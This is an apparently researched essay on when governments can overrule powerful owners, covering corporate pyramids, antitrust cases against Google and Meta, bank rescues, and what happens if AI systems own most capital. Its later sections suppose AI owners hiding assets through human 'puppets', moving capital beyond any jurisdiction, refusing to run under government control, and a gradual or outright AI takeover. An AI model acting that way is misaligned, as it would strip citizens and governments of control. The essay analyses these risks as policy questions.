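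Pyramids also disappeared from other industries, mostly in the 1940s. *The Great Pyramids of America*, by Eugene Kandel, Konstantin Kosenko and colleagues, links this to several reforms, including a tax on dividends that one company pays another. In the earlier example, profits from Cedar's steelworks passed through Birch and Alder before reaching the woman at the top. A 6 per cent tax on each payment between companies would cost her about 12 per cent of her dividends. With three more layers it would cost her about 27 per cent, so she would have a good reason to simplify the group. Other historians think the tax mattered little, because pyramids were already rare outside the utilities.

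Israel's parliament passed a similar law in December 2013. In 2010, a Bank of Israel study had found that ten groups controlled 41 per cent of the value of the country's listed companies. Concentration became a major political issue in 2011, when hundreds of thousands of people protested against high prices. Ynetnews' *Israel passes law to break up big conglomerates* reported that the law passed unopposed. The law banned new pyramids of more than two layers, gave existing ones four to six years to comply, and stopped large groups from controlling both major financial and major industrial companies.

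The number of companies in the third to fifth layers of pyramids fell from 67 in 2010 to 13 in September 2017, according to figures from Israel's securities regulator that XBMA cites. At IDB, one of the biggest groups, the number fell from 27 to 7. But IDB's former chairman, Nochi Dankner, had lost control because the group couldn't pay its debts, not because of the law. His successor later moved a large part of the group into another company he controlled. This removed a layer from the top, so four companies no longer counted as third-layer firms, although he was still in charge.

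The Jerusalem Post's *SEC Chairman Anti concentration law should spread corporate ownership among public* reported that the regulator's chairman warned against judging the law by the number of layers. He said the test was how widely the public came to own shares. An owner could comply by merging companies or taking them off the stock exchange, neither of which would spread ownership.

Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh (2021), in *Regulatory measures to dismantle pyramidal business groups*, compared reforms in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Israel. They stress the importance of rules designed specifically for business groups and applied consistently for years in a political climate that favours reform. The American utility law fits this description well, because regulators were still enforcing it 25 years later.

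### Google and Meta in court

American officials have recently tried to break up large technology companies under older antitrust laws, so far without success. They sued Google over its search business in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which accounts for nearly 40 per cent of Google's American searches, according to Michigan Public (2025).

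Judge Mehta did not order Google to sell part of its business because he could not find that enough of its dominance came from illegal conduct. If, for example, Google had 90 per cent of the market but would have had 80 per cent without the illegal contracts, a break-up would take away much that it had won lawfully. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but still allowed it to pay Apple for a place on the iPhone.

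These milder remedies have also been slow. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that they took effect on 3 February 2026, but that by late May Google had not had to share any data because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which competitors qualified. In November a technical committee was still advising the court on whether AI companies could receive Google's search results.

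A second judge, Leonie Brinkema, found in April 2025 that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopolies in advertising technology. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space on websites, but in September 2026 she too refused to order a sale. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that the government never identified a viable buyer. AdX relied on infrastructure with more than 100 million lines of code, and comparable migrations had taken five to eight years. Google could implement new rules of conduct within 15 months.

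The rules could still cost Google a good deal. Google can no longer require websites that use its advertising software to use AdX too, and it must give competing software access to AdX's bids. An expert for the government estimated that ending just one of Google's pricing rules would cut AdX's fee from 20 to about 16.6 per cent. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief". But Constantin (2026) noted in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission has said only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

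Meta won its case outright. Regulators did not oppose its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in 2020 to reverse both. By the time Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025, Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube, and he found that it no longer had a monopoly, if it ever had one. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the law the FTC used covers only present or imminent violations, so past monopoly power was not enough. Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026) reports the FTC's argument on appeal that he should have judged the market as it was when the agency sued.

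An appeals court will hear arguments in the Meta and Google search cases in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Google also plans to appeal Brinkema's finding on its advertising software. The companies have kept property that the government wanted them to sell, which is the subject of the third of the four tests. But they did so by persuading judges, and Congress could change the law those judges applied, as it did for utilities in 1935.

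| | Time taken | Who enforced it | What owners received | Whether control returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 5 years from lawsuit to final ruling | Federal courts | Shares in all 34 companies | Some companies merged again, without Rockefeller control |
| Zaibatsu | About 6 years | American occupation | Payment, but most of their wealth went in tax | Groups partly re-formed under managers and banks |
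| US utility pyramids | Up to 26 years | Securities regulator and courts | Shares or sale proceeds | Not in the old form |
| Israeli pyramids | 6 years from law to full effect | Parliament and regulators | Sale proceeds, or the same assets in fewer layers | Some owners never lost it |
| Google search | Over 6 years so far | Federal courts | No sale ordered | Google never lost it |
| Meta | Nearly 6 years so far | Federal courts | No sale ordered | Meta never lost it |

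### When holdings grow faster than a lawsuit

In the earlier example of compounding, AI systems held 13 per cent of a country's capital after 20 years. If the government sued at that point and the case took five years, as Standard Oil's did, the AI systems would hold 22 per cent by the final ruling. If separating their businesses took another eight years, they would hold 45 per cent by the end. If they delayed the process for 26 years, as Electric Bond and Share did, they would hold 82 per cent.

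Delay helped Meta because new competitors weakened the case that it was a monopolist, but such an owner would look more dominant at trial than when the case began if its share kept growing. Persuading a judge to order a breakup would be harder than proving dominance, because a judge who hesitated to separate AdX from Google would have far more reason to hesitate if the defendant's systems ran half the economy.

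The government might also have no antitrust case to bring. American law punishes firms for getting or keeping a monopoly by improper means, and AI systems that saved more than people and bought a modest part of every industry might never do that. Under the 1935 and 2013 laws, officials didn't have to prove misconduct, only count layers of companies or identify prohibited combinations of businesses. A legislature could similarly limit the share of capital that any one owner controls, but it would need to define "one owner" carefully, because copies of the same AI system could run 34 companies as a single group without any of them owning shares in another.

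A forced sale at a fair price also leaves the seller's wealth intact. AI systems that had to sell a power company for $10 billion could invest the money in data centres and keep accumulating capital at the same rate. To slow them, the government would have to take some of the money, as Japan's did with its levy. It could also freeze new acquisitions while the case continued. The occupation authorities froze the zaibatsu's assets before deciding which companies to split.

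## Governments that depend on the firms they regulate

A government that could break up or seize a company may still hold back because it fears what the company's collapse would do to everyone else. Investors around the world panicked after the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008. For the rest of that year, officials mostly rescued large financial firms that were about to fail, though the owners lost much more in some rescues than in others.

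### How the prospect of rescue helps a bank grow

Banks borrow from one another and from the same investors. When a big bank stops paying its debts, its lenders lose money, some of them can't pay their own debts, and depositors at other banks withdraw their savings in case their bank is next. Governments therefore tend to rescue big banks. Investors who expect a rescue may charge a bank too little for the risk they are taking, according to GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014).

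Suppose a bank has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. They need an extra 0.5 percentage points of interest to cover that risk. If they expect the government to repay them in four failures out of five, they need only 0.1 points. The bank saves

*p* × *l* × *q* = 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent,

where *p* is the chance of failure, *l* is the fraction lenders would lose and *q* is the chance of a rescue. On $500 billion of debt, that comes to $2 billion a year. The bank can use the money to offer cheaper loans than its smaller rivals and take their customers. Its failure would then do more damage, which makes a rescue more likely still.

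The saving grows in bad times. If the chance of failure rises to 5 per cent, the same bank saves $10 billion a year. GAO compared what American banks paid on their bonds, and its results roughly fit this. It found that large banks had a clear advantage during the crisis of 2007–09. For 2011–13, large banks paid more than small ones with the same credit risk in more than half of its 42 statistical models, according to Finadium's *Too big to fail and bank funding costs*. A GAO official told Congress that the advantage "may have declined or reversed", but that it could return if lending became riskier, American Banker reported.

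Other methods gave much larger figures. The IMF estimated in 2014 that the expectation of rescue had recently been worth up to $70 billion a year to the biggest American banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. The estimates vary so much because nobody can observe what a large bank would pay to borrow if a rescue were impossible.

The advantage shrank partly because banks became safer and partly because a rescue of their creditors became less certain. Regulators made banks fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money. A 2010 law let American officials take over a failing financial group, dismiss its managers and impose losses on its shareholders and creditors while its essential business kept running. Credit rating agencies and large investors told GAO that this power had affected their views, though some doubted it would work if several big firms failed together.

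A government that promises never to rescue a failing firm struggles to make that promise credible, much as the Stuart kings struggled to convince lenders that they would repay. The promise is sensible in a calm year, but when a large bank is about to fail, breaking the promise may do less damage than keeping it.

### AIG and the nine banks

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had promised to cover losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, much of it tied to mortgages. As that debt lost value in 2008, AIG's trading partners demanded cash it didn't have. On 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In return the government took 79.9 per cent of the company, and officials replaced its chief executive. The old shareholders kept about a fifth of a company that would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

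AIG's trading partners, many of them large banks, did much better. They received full value on contracts that would have been worth far less in a bankruptcy. GAO noted that government help for individual firms in the crisis also benefited the firms that had dealt with them.

Four weeks later the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, summoned the heads of nine large banks to Washington and pressed them to accept a total of $125 billion. In exchange, the government received preferred shares that paid a 5 per cent dividend at first and carried almost no voting rights. Paulson didn't ask any of the chief executives to resign. Citigroup soon needed more help, and by the summer of 2009 the government owned about a third of it. Citigroup's chief executive, Vikram Pandit, stayed until 2012.

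Different bargaining positions explain some of the contrast. AIG had no other lender and only hours to find one. Several of the nine banks didn't want the money, but Paulson wanted all of them to take it so that accepting it would not mark any bank as weak. He could hardly have insisted on dismissing executives who hadn't asked for help.

That doesn't explain Citigroup, which badly needed the help. Sheila Bair, who ran the agency that insures bank deposits, wanted Pandit replaced but lost the argument. Other officials feared that wiping out one bank's shareholders would lead investors to abandon the next bank. Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the IMF, offered a less flattering explanation in "The Quiet Coup" (2009), arguing that Wall Street had captured the government through campaign donations, through bankers who took government jobs, and by persuading officials that what was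 good for big banks was good for the country.

Johnson's explanation and the fear of panic are hard to separate, because officials who trusted bankers would also have believed their warnings. But Lehman had good connections too, and Paulson let it fail. General Motors was also well connected in Washington, yet the government forced out its chief executive in March 2009, and the bankruptcy that followed left the old shareholders with almost nothing. Officials could treat General Motors more harshly than Citigroup without risking a panic, because forcing out a carmaker's chief executive doesn't lead depositors to withdraw their savings.

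AIG's former chief executive, Hank Greenberg, sued over the 79.9 per cent stake through a company that had been AIG's largest shareholder. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal right to take the shares, but he awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court threw out the claim two years later. On the third of the four tests, AIG's owners lost most of their property and couldn't get it back.

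### Leniency towards large banks

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. The US Justice Department agreed to drop criminal charges after five years if the bank reformed. HSBC also paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of its pretax profit that year. No HSBC executive faced charges over the laundering.

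The following March, Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might damage the national or even the world economy. In May he told a House committee that no bank was too big to jail and that his department would bring any case it could prove.

Holder's clarification is hard to reconcile with the HSBC case. In 2016 the Republican staff of a House committee published internal records showing that the department's own money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting the bank. British authorities warned senior officials about the consequences, and those officials overruled the specialists because they feared for the financial system. The committee staff had a partisan interest in embarrassing Holder, but the records support his first statement better than his second.

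The fear that criminal charges could destroy a large firm had some basis. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over the Enron scandal, and little of it was left by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction. But in 2014 Credit Suisse and the French bank BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to American charges and stayed open, because regulators let them keep the licences they needed. Prosecutors can also charge bankers without charging the bank, so a country's need for a working bank is no reason to spare the people who run it. However, it is often difficult to prove what a senior executive knew.

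### Who lost when Credit Suisse failed

Credit Suisse survived its guilty plea, but a run by its depositors brought it down in March 2023. Over one weekend, the Swiss government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy it, and used emergency powers to bypass a shareholder vote at either bank. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses and guarantee up to 100 billion francs of emergency lending, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

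Depositors lost nothing, and Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs. The regulator, FINMA, wrote off about 16 billion francs of the bank's AT1 bonds, which pay high interest because investors can lose everything in a crisis. Investors were furious because shareholders normally lose everything before any bondholder does. The finance ministry cancelled the top executives' bonuses and cut those of the next two ranks by 50 and 25 per cent.

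In October 2025 a Swiss administrative court found that the write-off lacked a sufficient legal basis, as Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains. FINMA and UBS appealed. The supreme court suspended the ruling during the appeal, so the bonds remained worthless. The case was still pending in October 2026.

Investors have also tried to recover their money outside Switzerland. One group sued Switzerland in New York for about $370 million, but an appeals court held in July 2026 that the country was immune because it had acted as a regulator, according to Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*. Japanese bondholders have begun arbitration under a trade agreement, according to *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* (Khosa, 2026), written for a law firm that is organising similar claims.

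In September 2026, Switzerland's supreme court upheld the cuts to Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses, overturning a ruling that might have helped about 1,000 former employees. The court reasoned that paying the bonuses later would still let the bankers benefit from state aid.

The rescue shows that a government can badly need a bank to keep working and still take billions from people with claims on the bank. If the bondholders eventually win, the Swiss state may have to compensate them, but it will still have used its power when it needed to.

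### UBS's fight over capital

The rescue left Switzerland with one giant bank, UBS, whose balance sheet is about twice the size of the Swiss economy. The government wants UBS to hold enough capital to survive the loss of its foreign businesses.

Suppose UBS values a foreign subsidiary at $10 billion. Under the current rules, it must back 60 per cent of that, or $6 billion, with capital. At least $4.5 billion must be shareholders' money, and the rest can come from AT1 bonds. If UBS could sell the subsidiary for only $2 billion in a crisis, it would lose $8 billion, and the $2 billion not covered by that backing would fall on capital that protects the rest of the bank. The government proposed requiring shareholders' money to back the full $10 billion.

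UBS lobbied hard and won some concessions. In April 2026 the government dropped plans for stricter treatment of software and deferred tax assets, according to Business Day's *Switzerland softens proposed UBS capital rules but keeps key demand* (2026). In September the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 to lower the main requirement to 90 per cent, Bloomberg's *UBS Vows to Keep Fighting Swiss Capital Push After Vote Defeat* reported. UBS had wanted to use far more AT1 bonds instead. In November a lower-house committee chose 90 per cent over 80 per cent by 13 votes to 12, according to UA.News' *Swiss committee backs 90% capital coverage for UBS structures*. The full lower house was due to vote in December, and Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS* reported that the Social Democrats might seek a referendum if parliament weakened the rules.

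At 90 per cent, UBS would need about $16 billion of extra capital. Swissinfo's *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS* reports that the bank made $5.8 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it could build up the capital in about a year and a half by paying no dividends. Its shareholders would still own that capital, but the bank couldn't pay it out to them. One shareholder, Artisan Partners, claimed that the rules could cut UBS's market value by $36 billion and urged the bank to leave Switzerland, according to Realtid's *Bakslag för UBS*.

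Threatening to leave is a common form of structural power, but the threat is weaker from a bank that the state fears having to rescue. If UBS left, Switzerland would lose jobs and tax revenue, but it would no longer have to back all of the bank's foreign business. So far UBS has gotten the rules softened but has not come close to stopping them.

### OpenAI and the federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to Tangermann's *No Bailouts*. She was talking about the enormous sums needed for AI chips and data centres. If the government guaranteed the loans, lenders would charge less interest, but taxpayers would have to repay whatever OpenAI couldn't. Gizmodo reports that when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment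 in chips, she replied "Exactly".

Friar withdrew the remark within hours. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout and that if one company failed, others would take its place. He also said that he didn't think anyone had really asked for a bailout, and that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier (CNBC, 2025).

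Sacks's argument depends on rivals surviving when one company fails. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) agreed that technology companies are unlike banks, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. The dotcom crash supports them. The Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, and the government let hundreds of internet companies fail. But those companies had raised most of their money by selling shares, so their failure hurt investors without setting off a long chain of defaults.

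A government can also help an industry without calling it a rescue. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for help through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They apply it to a bill the Senate passed in November 2026 that would make data centres easier to build. The term doesn't seem to fit that bill well, because faster permits would help a healthy newcomer as much as an indebted company, and more data centres could reduce the value of existing ones. The term would better fit a government stake like the one in Intel, or a large contract for a company running out of cash.

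### How much now depends on AI companies

AI companies have borrowed much more since Friar spoke. In mid-2026, the biggest technology companies had over $4 trillion in commitments that did not appear on their balance sheets, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a summary of a European Central Bank report. Some of the debt will last longer than the chips it pays for.

The companies also finance one another. Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites IMF figures for 14 deals that combined about $300 billion of share purchases with $650 billion of debt and were linked to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. It also says Nvidia has given guarantees that could cost it up to $118 billion. If an AI company defaulted on its data centre leases, its chip supplier could therefore lose both a customer and the money it had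 guaranteed. The investor Steve Eisman said an OpenAI bankruptcy would immediately put the United States into recession (Asianet Newsable's *Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Is Now So Important*). He offered no estimate to support this, and said he wasn't predicting a bankruptcy.

Savers are exposed as well. Realtid reports that American technology and AI companies make up between 16 and 26 per cent of shareholdings in parts of the euro area's financial sector outside banking. If those shares halved in value, the holders would lose 8 to 13 per cent of their share portfolios, a serious loss for a pension fund but not usually enough to ruin it. Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’* describes a more concentrated bet. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund held Anthropic shares worth about $15 billion at the price set for the company's stock market debut in November 2026, and Amazon and Alphabet together owned close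 to 30 per cent of the company.

The ECB thinks euro area banks could absorb a fall in AI shares but sees more danger in investment funds and other lightly regulated lenders, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*. No company needed rescuing after the sell-off of 5 November 2026, but a wave of defaults would be a more serious test.

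Governments could also come to depend on AI companies for daily work. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that firms and public authorities rely heavily on "a small cluster of third-party providers". It is unclear how quickly an agency could switch. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but having several suppliers helps only if staff can move their work from one to another before something important stops.

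### Keeping the firm without its owners

A state that depends on a company's operations doesn't necessarily depend on its owners. In April 2025 the British government feared that the Chinese owner of British Steel would shut the country's last two blast furnaces. Parliament met on a Saturday and that day passed a law letting ministers direct the plant. The steelworkers went on making steel under the government's direction, though the owner kept its shares. In 2023 American officials similarly protected every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and reopened it under a new chief executive, while its shareholders lost their investment.

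The people who know how to run a company are harder to replace. In March 2009 AIG, by then nearly 80 per cent owned by the government, paid $165 million in bonuses to staff in the division that had ruined it. AIG argued that its contracts required the payments and that it needed the staff to unwind their own trades. The government let the payments go ahead despite public outrage. OpenAI's board had similar trouble with its staff when it dismissed Altman.

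If OpenAI went bankrupt, its models would still work, and a court could keep them running while it looked for a buyer. A rival could take over the data centres and hire the engineers. A takeover would be much harder if rivals had borrowed from the same lenders and were failing too, or if the engineers refused to stay. A government may also decide it needs a particular manager. According to Horowitz, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026 after pressure from President Trump. If that is right, the government used its influence over a company it depended on to restore the person in charge, whereas at AIG it had removed him.

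Regulators now make large banks plan for their own failure, so that officials can remove the owners and keep essential services running. Credit Suisse had such a plan, but the Swiss government arranged the bank's sale to UBS instead. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

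## Whether states could still overrule owners in an automated economy

Switzerland could take Credit Suisse from its shareholders over a weekend partly because another bank employed people who could run it. Governments that overruled powerful owners usually also knew what the owners held, had officials and soldiers who obeyed them, had other sources of revenue, and faced owners who couldn't move the property out of reach. If AI systems owned most of the capital and did most of the work, each of these advantages could weaken, though a few might instead grow stronger.

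### What a government needs to overrule an owner

A government can't tax or seize assets it can't find. Japanese officials froze bank deposits before their 1946 levy, and AI could make assets much easier to find by reading every account in the country. But AIs that own assets could also hide. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) mention in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that such AIs might operate through human "puppets" or outside the law. Physical equipment is harder to conceal than its owner, because a data centre's electricity use shows up on a meter.

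The government also needs officials and soldiers who obey. Peru's generals could send troops to take over the sugar estates in 1969, whereas British ministers in 1914 couldn't count on cavalry officers from landed families. Machines doing these jobs would have no family ties to landowners, but whoever controlled their software would control them. A government that bought drones from a private company would have to be sure that neither the company nor the drones could override its orders.

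The government must then be able to run what it takes. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, it lost its British technicians. A government that could copy the AI systems running a refinery and give them new instructions would be much better off than Iran was, because software costs almost nothing to copy. If the systems would not run under government control and no person remembered how to run a refinery, the government would be worse off than Venezuela, which could hire new engineers after dismissing nearly half its oil company's staff.

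If owners refuse to pay tax during a dispute with the government, how long it can hold out depends on its other revenue. Suppose the government collects 40 per cent of all income in tax, and AI systems own 90 per cent of the capital. While capital earns 30 per cent of national income, the AI systems' taxes come to about 11 per cent of national income. If they refused to pay, the government would still collect 29 per cent. After full automation, when capital earns all income, their taxes would come to 36 per cent, and a refusal would leave the government with 4 per cent. It could save for such a dispute, but the savings would be of little use if they consisted of shares in the same AI-owned companies.

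### Why capital might become harder to hold

An owner can't move a data centre once it's built, but can build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel use an example to show how quickly this could shift capital between countries. An investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all she earns. One country raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If her capital earns 5 per cent a year and doesn't wear out, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. If it earns 100 per cent, as it might in a very fast-growing economy, this takes about seven months.

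Short-lived equipment has the same effect even at ordinary returns. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value each year. If the investor earns 5 per cent after that loss, her total grows from 200 to 210 in the first year. The equipment she has stopped replacing falls in value from 100 to 70 over that year, so she already has 140 in the other country.

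The need for workers also keeps capital in place. A carmaker that leaves Germany has to find skilled staff somewhere else, but an automated factory could operate in a desert. Trammell and Patel think new technology might let large amounts of capital operate in international waters or in space, beyond any country's jurisdiction.

Governments can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States passed a law imposing a 30 per cent tax on payments from America to foreign banks that hid American clients, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such pressure works partly because havens have small economies. Trammell and Patel warn that if growth came from capital alone, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the countries pressuring it.

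Today's data centres are hard to move. A large one needs land, cooling and a grid connection that can take years to arrange, and Texas delayed new ones by refusing to connect them. Most of their advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines that only one Dutch company makes. A few governments can therefore influence where the chips go, as the United States has done by restricting exports to China. An owner who moved their data centre to a ship in the Pacific would still need new chips every few years.

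Dependence on imported chips could also hurt a government that expropriated a data centre. If suppliers refused to sell it replacements and the equipment lost 30 per cent of its value a year, only about a third would remain after three years. The oil that Iran nationalised in 1951, by contrast, did not deteriorate with age.

Governments could focus on things that owners can't take with them if they leave. Growiec and colleagues discuss taxes on land and energy, and a proposal by Larsen and others to make companies buy a permit before they build computing hardware or robots. An owner who had paid for a permit couldn't recover the money by leaving. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, and nobody would be willing to own a site that was taxed at more than it earned. Until that share rises, sites and power lines will probably be more useful to governments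 for controlling AI owners than for raising large sums from them.

### Whether democracy depends on people's work

A state's power to overrule AI owners would help citizens only if the government wanted to use it. In a democracy, voters can demand that it does, but people disagree about whether democracy would survive once nobody needed the voters' work.

In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain the vote as a promise that elites make under threat. In a dictatorship, the elite holds all the power that institutions confer (de jure power). But ordinary people sometimes gain de facto power, the ability to get their way by force, for instance when a lost war or a depression makes it easier to organise a revolt. The elite could offer them cheaper bread, but people know it could withdraw the offer once the threat had passed. The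 vote is a much more believable promise because it lets people set policy themselves in later years.

The elite can also use force. Suppose it would lose 30 to higher taxes under democracy, 40 to damage and lost trade if it crushed the protests, and 100 in a revolution. It would then extend the vote, because that loses it the least. If machines did the work and policed the streets, it might lose only 5 by crushing the protests, and it would do that instead.

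Trammell and Patel credit Garfinkel (2021) with the argument that automation would undermine democracy. Voters might also demand more redistribution once most people had no wages, which would make democracy more expensive for the owners.

Acemoglu and Robinson expect industrialists to accept democracy more readily than landowners do, for three reasons. Factories are harder to tax than land, so industrialists have less to fear from voters. Industrialists also lose more from unrest, because they need workers and trading partners to cooperate. Finally, forced labour, such as slavery, works better in farming than in industry, so landowners have more to lose if voters abolish it. Owners of automated factories would be even harder to tax than industrialists are now and would have no use for forced labour, but unrest among people they didn't employ might do them little harm. It is unclear which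 of these differences would matter most.

Trammell and Patel write that real power may lie in "being necessary for production or in being sufficient for destruction". AI might give more people the power to destroy by making viruses easier to engineer. They think a society could find a deliberate way to give its citizens enough disruptive power to demand a say in the law, much as office workers go to the gym to replace the exercise people used to get from their jobs. They don't suggest that workers should blackmail the rich.

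Their reply has something in common with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which people won the vote by threatening to overthrow the elite rather than by being productive. But that threat was useful for bargaining because the crowd had a good reason to stop once it had won the vote. Someone with a virus can't promise that nobody else will release one, so owners would gain little by giving in. A "Gradual Disempowerment" co-author, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, added that viruses endanger people more than they endanger states. As states came to run on machines, the threat would weaken, and governments might start to treat a large human population as a liability.

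People who already live in democracies start from a better position than those who had to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think democracies tend to last because parties and unions form around them and defend them, and because the majority gains more control over the army. This advantage would still help after full automation if an elected government firmly controlled the armed forces when machines took over the fighting, but it would help much less if a general or a manufacturer controlled the machines.

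### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are the closest known examples of governments that don't need their citizens' work. A small workforce, much of which is foreign in the Gulf, can produce most of a country's export income, and rulers can use the money to keep taxes low and reward their supporters.

Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no country with a high income from oil and gas had become democratic since 1960, though some with modest amounts, such as Mexico, had. He also cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies that found oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. In most studies, oil's clearest effect is to keep dictatorships in place, and there is less evidence that it brings down democracies.

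Haber and Menaldo challenged such findings in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country whose rulers frighten away other industries will depend more on oil, so oil and dictatorship could occur together even if oil did no political harm. They compared each country with itself over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found no sign that relying on natural resources promoted dictatorship. They concluded that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had benefited politically or been unaffected.

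Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the result depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as those without it. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500 of oil per person. They also objected to the count of 45 countries because, although many oil states became more democratic, states without oil made much more progress.

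Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took most of the profit themselves. If Andersen and Ross are right, this made those governments less answerable to their own citizens. A government that seized capital owned by AI systems might also become less answerable.

The timing fits their explanation, but much else changed around 1980, and Ross was defending a result he had first published in 2001. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and political freedom. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Ross himself says researchers don't agree on how oil would affect democracy.

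Norway is the usual exception. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, cites Norway and Botswana as countries that have done well from their resources while others did badly. Norway found its first big oilfield in 1969, more than half a century after all its adults gained the vote. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Norway therefore fits the finding that oil mostly protects existing dictatorships, and its example suggests that countries would do better to secure democratic control before automation than to try to win it afterwards. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so their government has never stopped depending on them.

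The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens' schools, hospitals and government jobs. Their record suggests that people whose labour the state doesn't need may live comfortably without much political power. But these monarchies still need human soldiers and police, as well as millions of migrant workers, so we can't infer from their record how rulers would treat citizens if machines could both do the work and put down a revolt.

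### Taxes that assume people stay in charge

Growiec and colleagues work out in their survey which policies would keep incomes from becoming extremely unequal. In their model, production needs hardware, such as computers and robots, and instructions from either people or AI. Once AI can do every essential task, instructions become plentiful and hardware is the scarce input, so nearly all income goes to whoever owns the hardware.

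A tax on the use of AI software, such as a charge for each piece of text a model processes, might work at first but would raise less and less. Growiec and colleagues think taxes on hardware would keep raising money. Suppose all income comes from capital, and the government takes half of it and shares the money equally. Someone with ten times the average income would end up with 5.5 times the average, and someone with no capital would receive half the average. But the rich person would still own as much capital as before and have a reason to lobby for smaller payments or move abroad.

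For that reason they also favour universal basic capital, which would give everyone shares that they could not sell. Unlike a tax, this would spread ownership as well as income. They are less confident about taxing consumption, which works well while people buy most of what the economy produces. If AI systems used most of the output to build more machines, a tax on human consumption would not cover that output.

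Growiec and colleagues also describe two outcomes in which AI systems own property. In a dual economy, AI systems respect people's property but accumulate capital faster, until the human share becomes negligible. In the other outcome, AI systems take everything, and human tax policy becomes irrelevant. Growiec and colleagues assume for the rest of the survey that people avoid an AI takeover, though a short section near the end returns to AI systems that keep part of the income.

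The survey assumes that owners pay their taxes, so it can show which tax would reduce inequality but not whether a government could make an AI owner pay. Growiec and colleagues treat income that goes to AI systems like income that goes to foreigners, since citizens lose it either way. But the two kinds of owner could differ greatly in a dispute with the government. A foreign oil company may have a navy's support, but it doesn't supply the host country's tax inspectors, whereas AI systems might do the inspectors' work.

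The model also implies that inequality among people would fall as AI systems took a larger share of capital income, because the rich would have less capital income to set them apart. People's total income would be lower than if they had kept that share. Inequality statistics that covered only households could therefore look reassuring during a gradual takeover.

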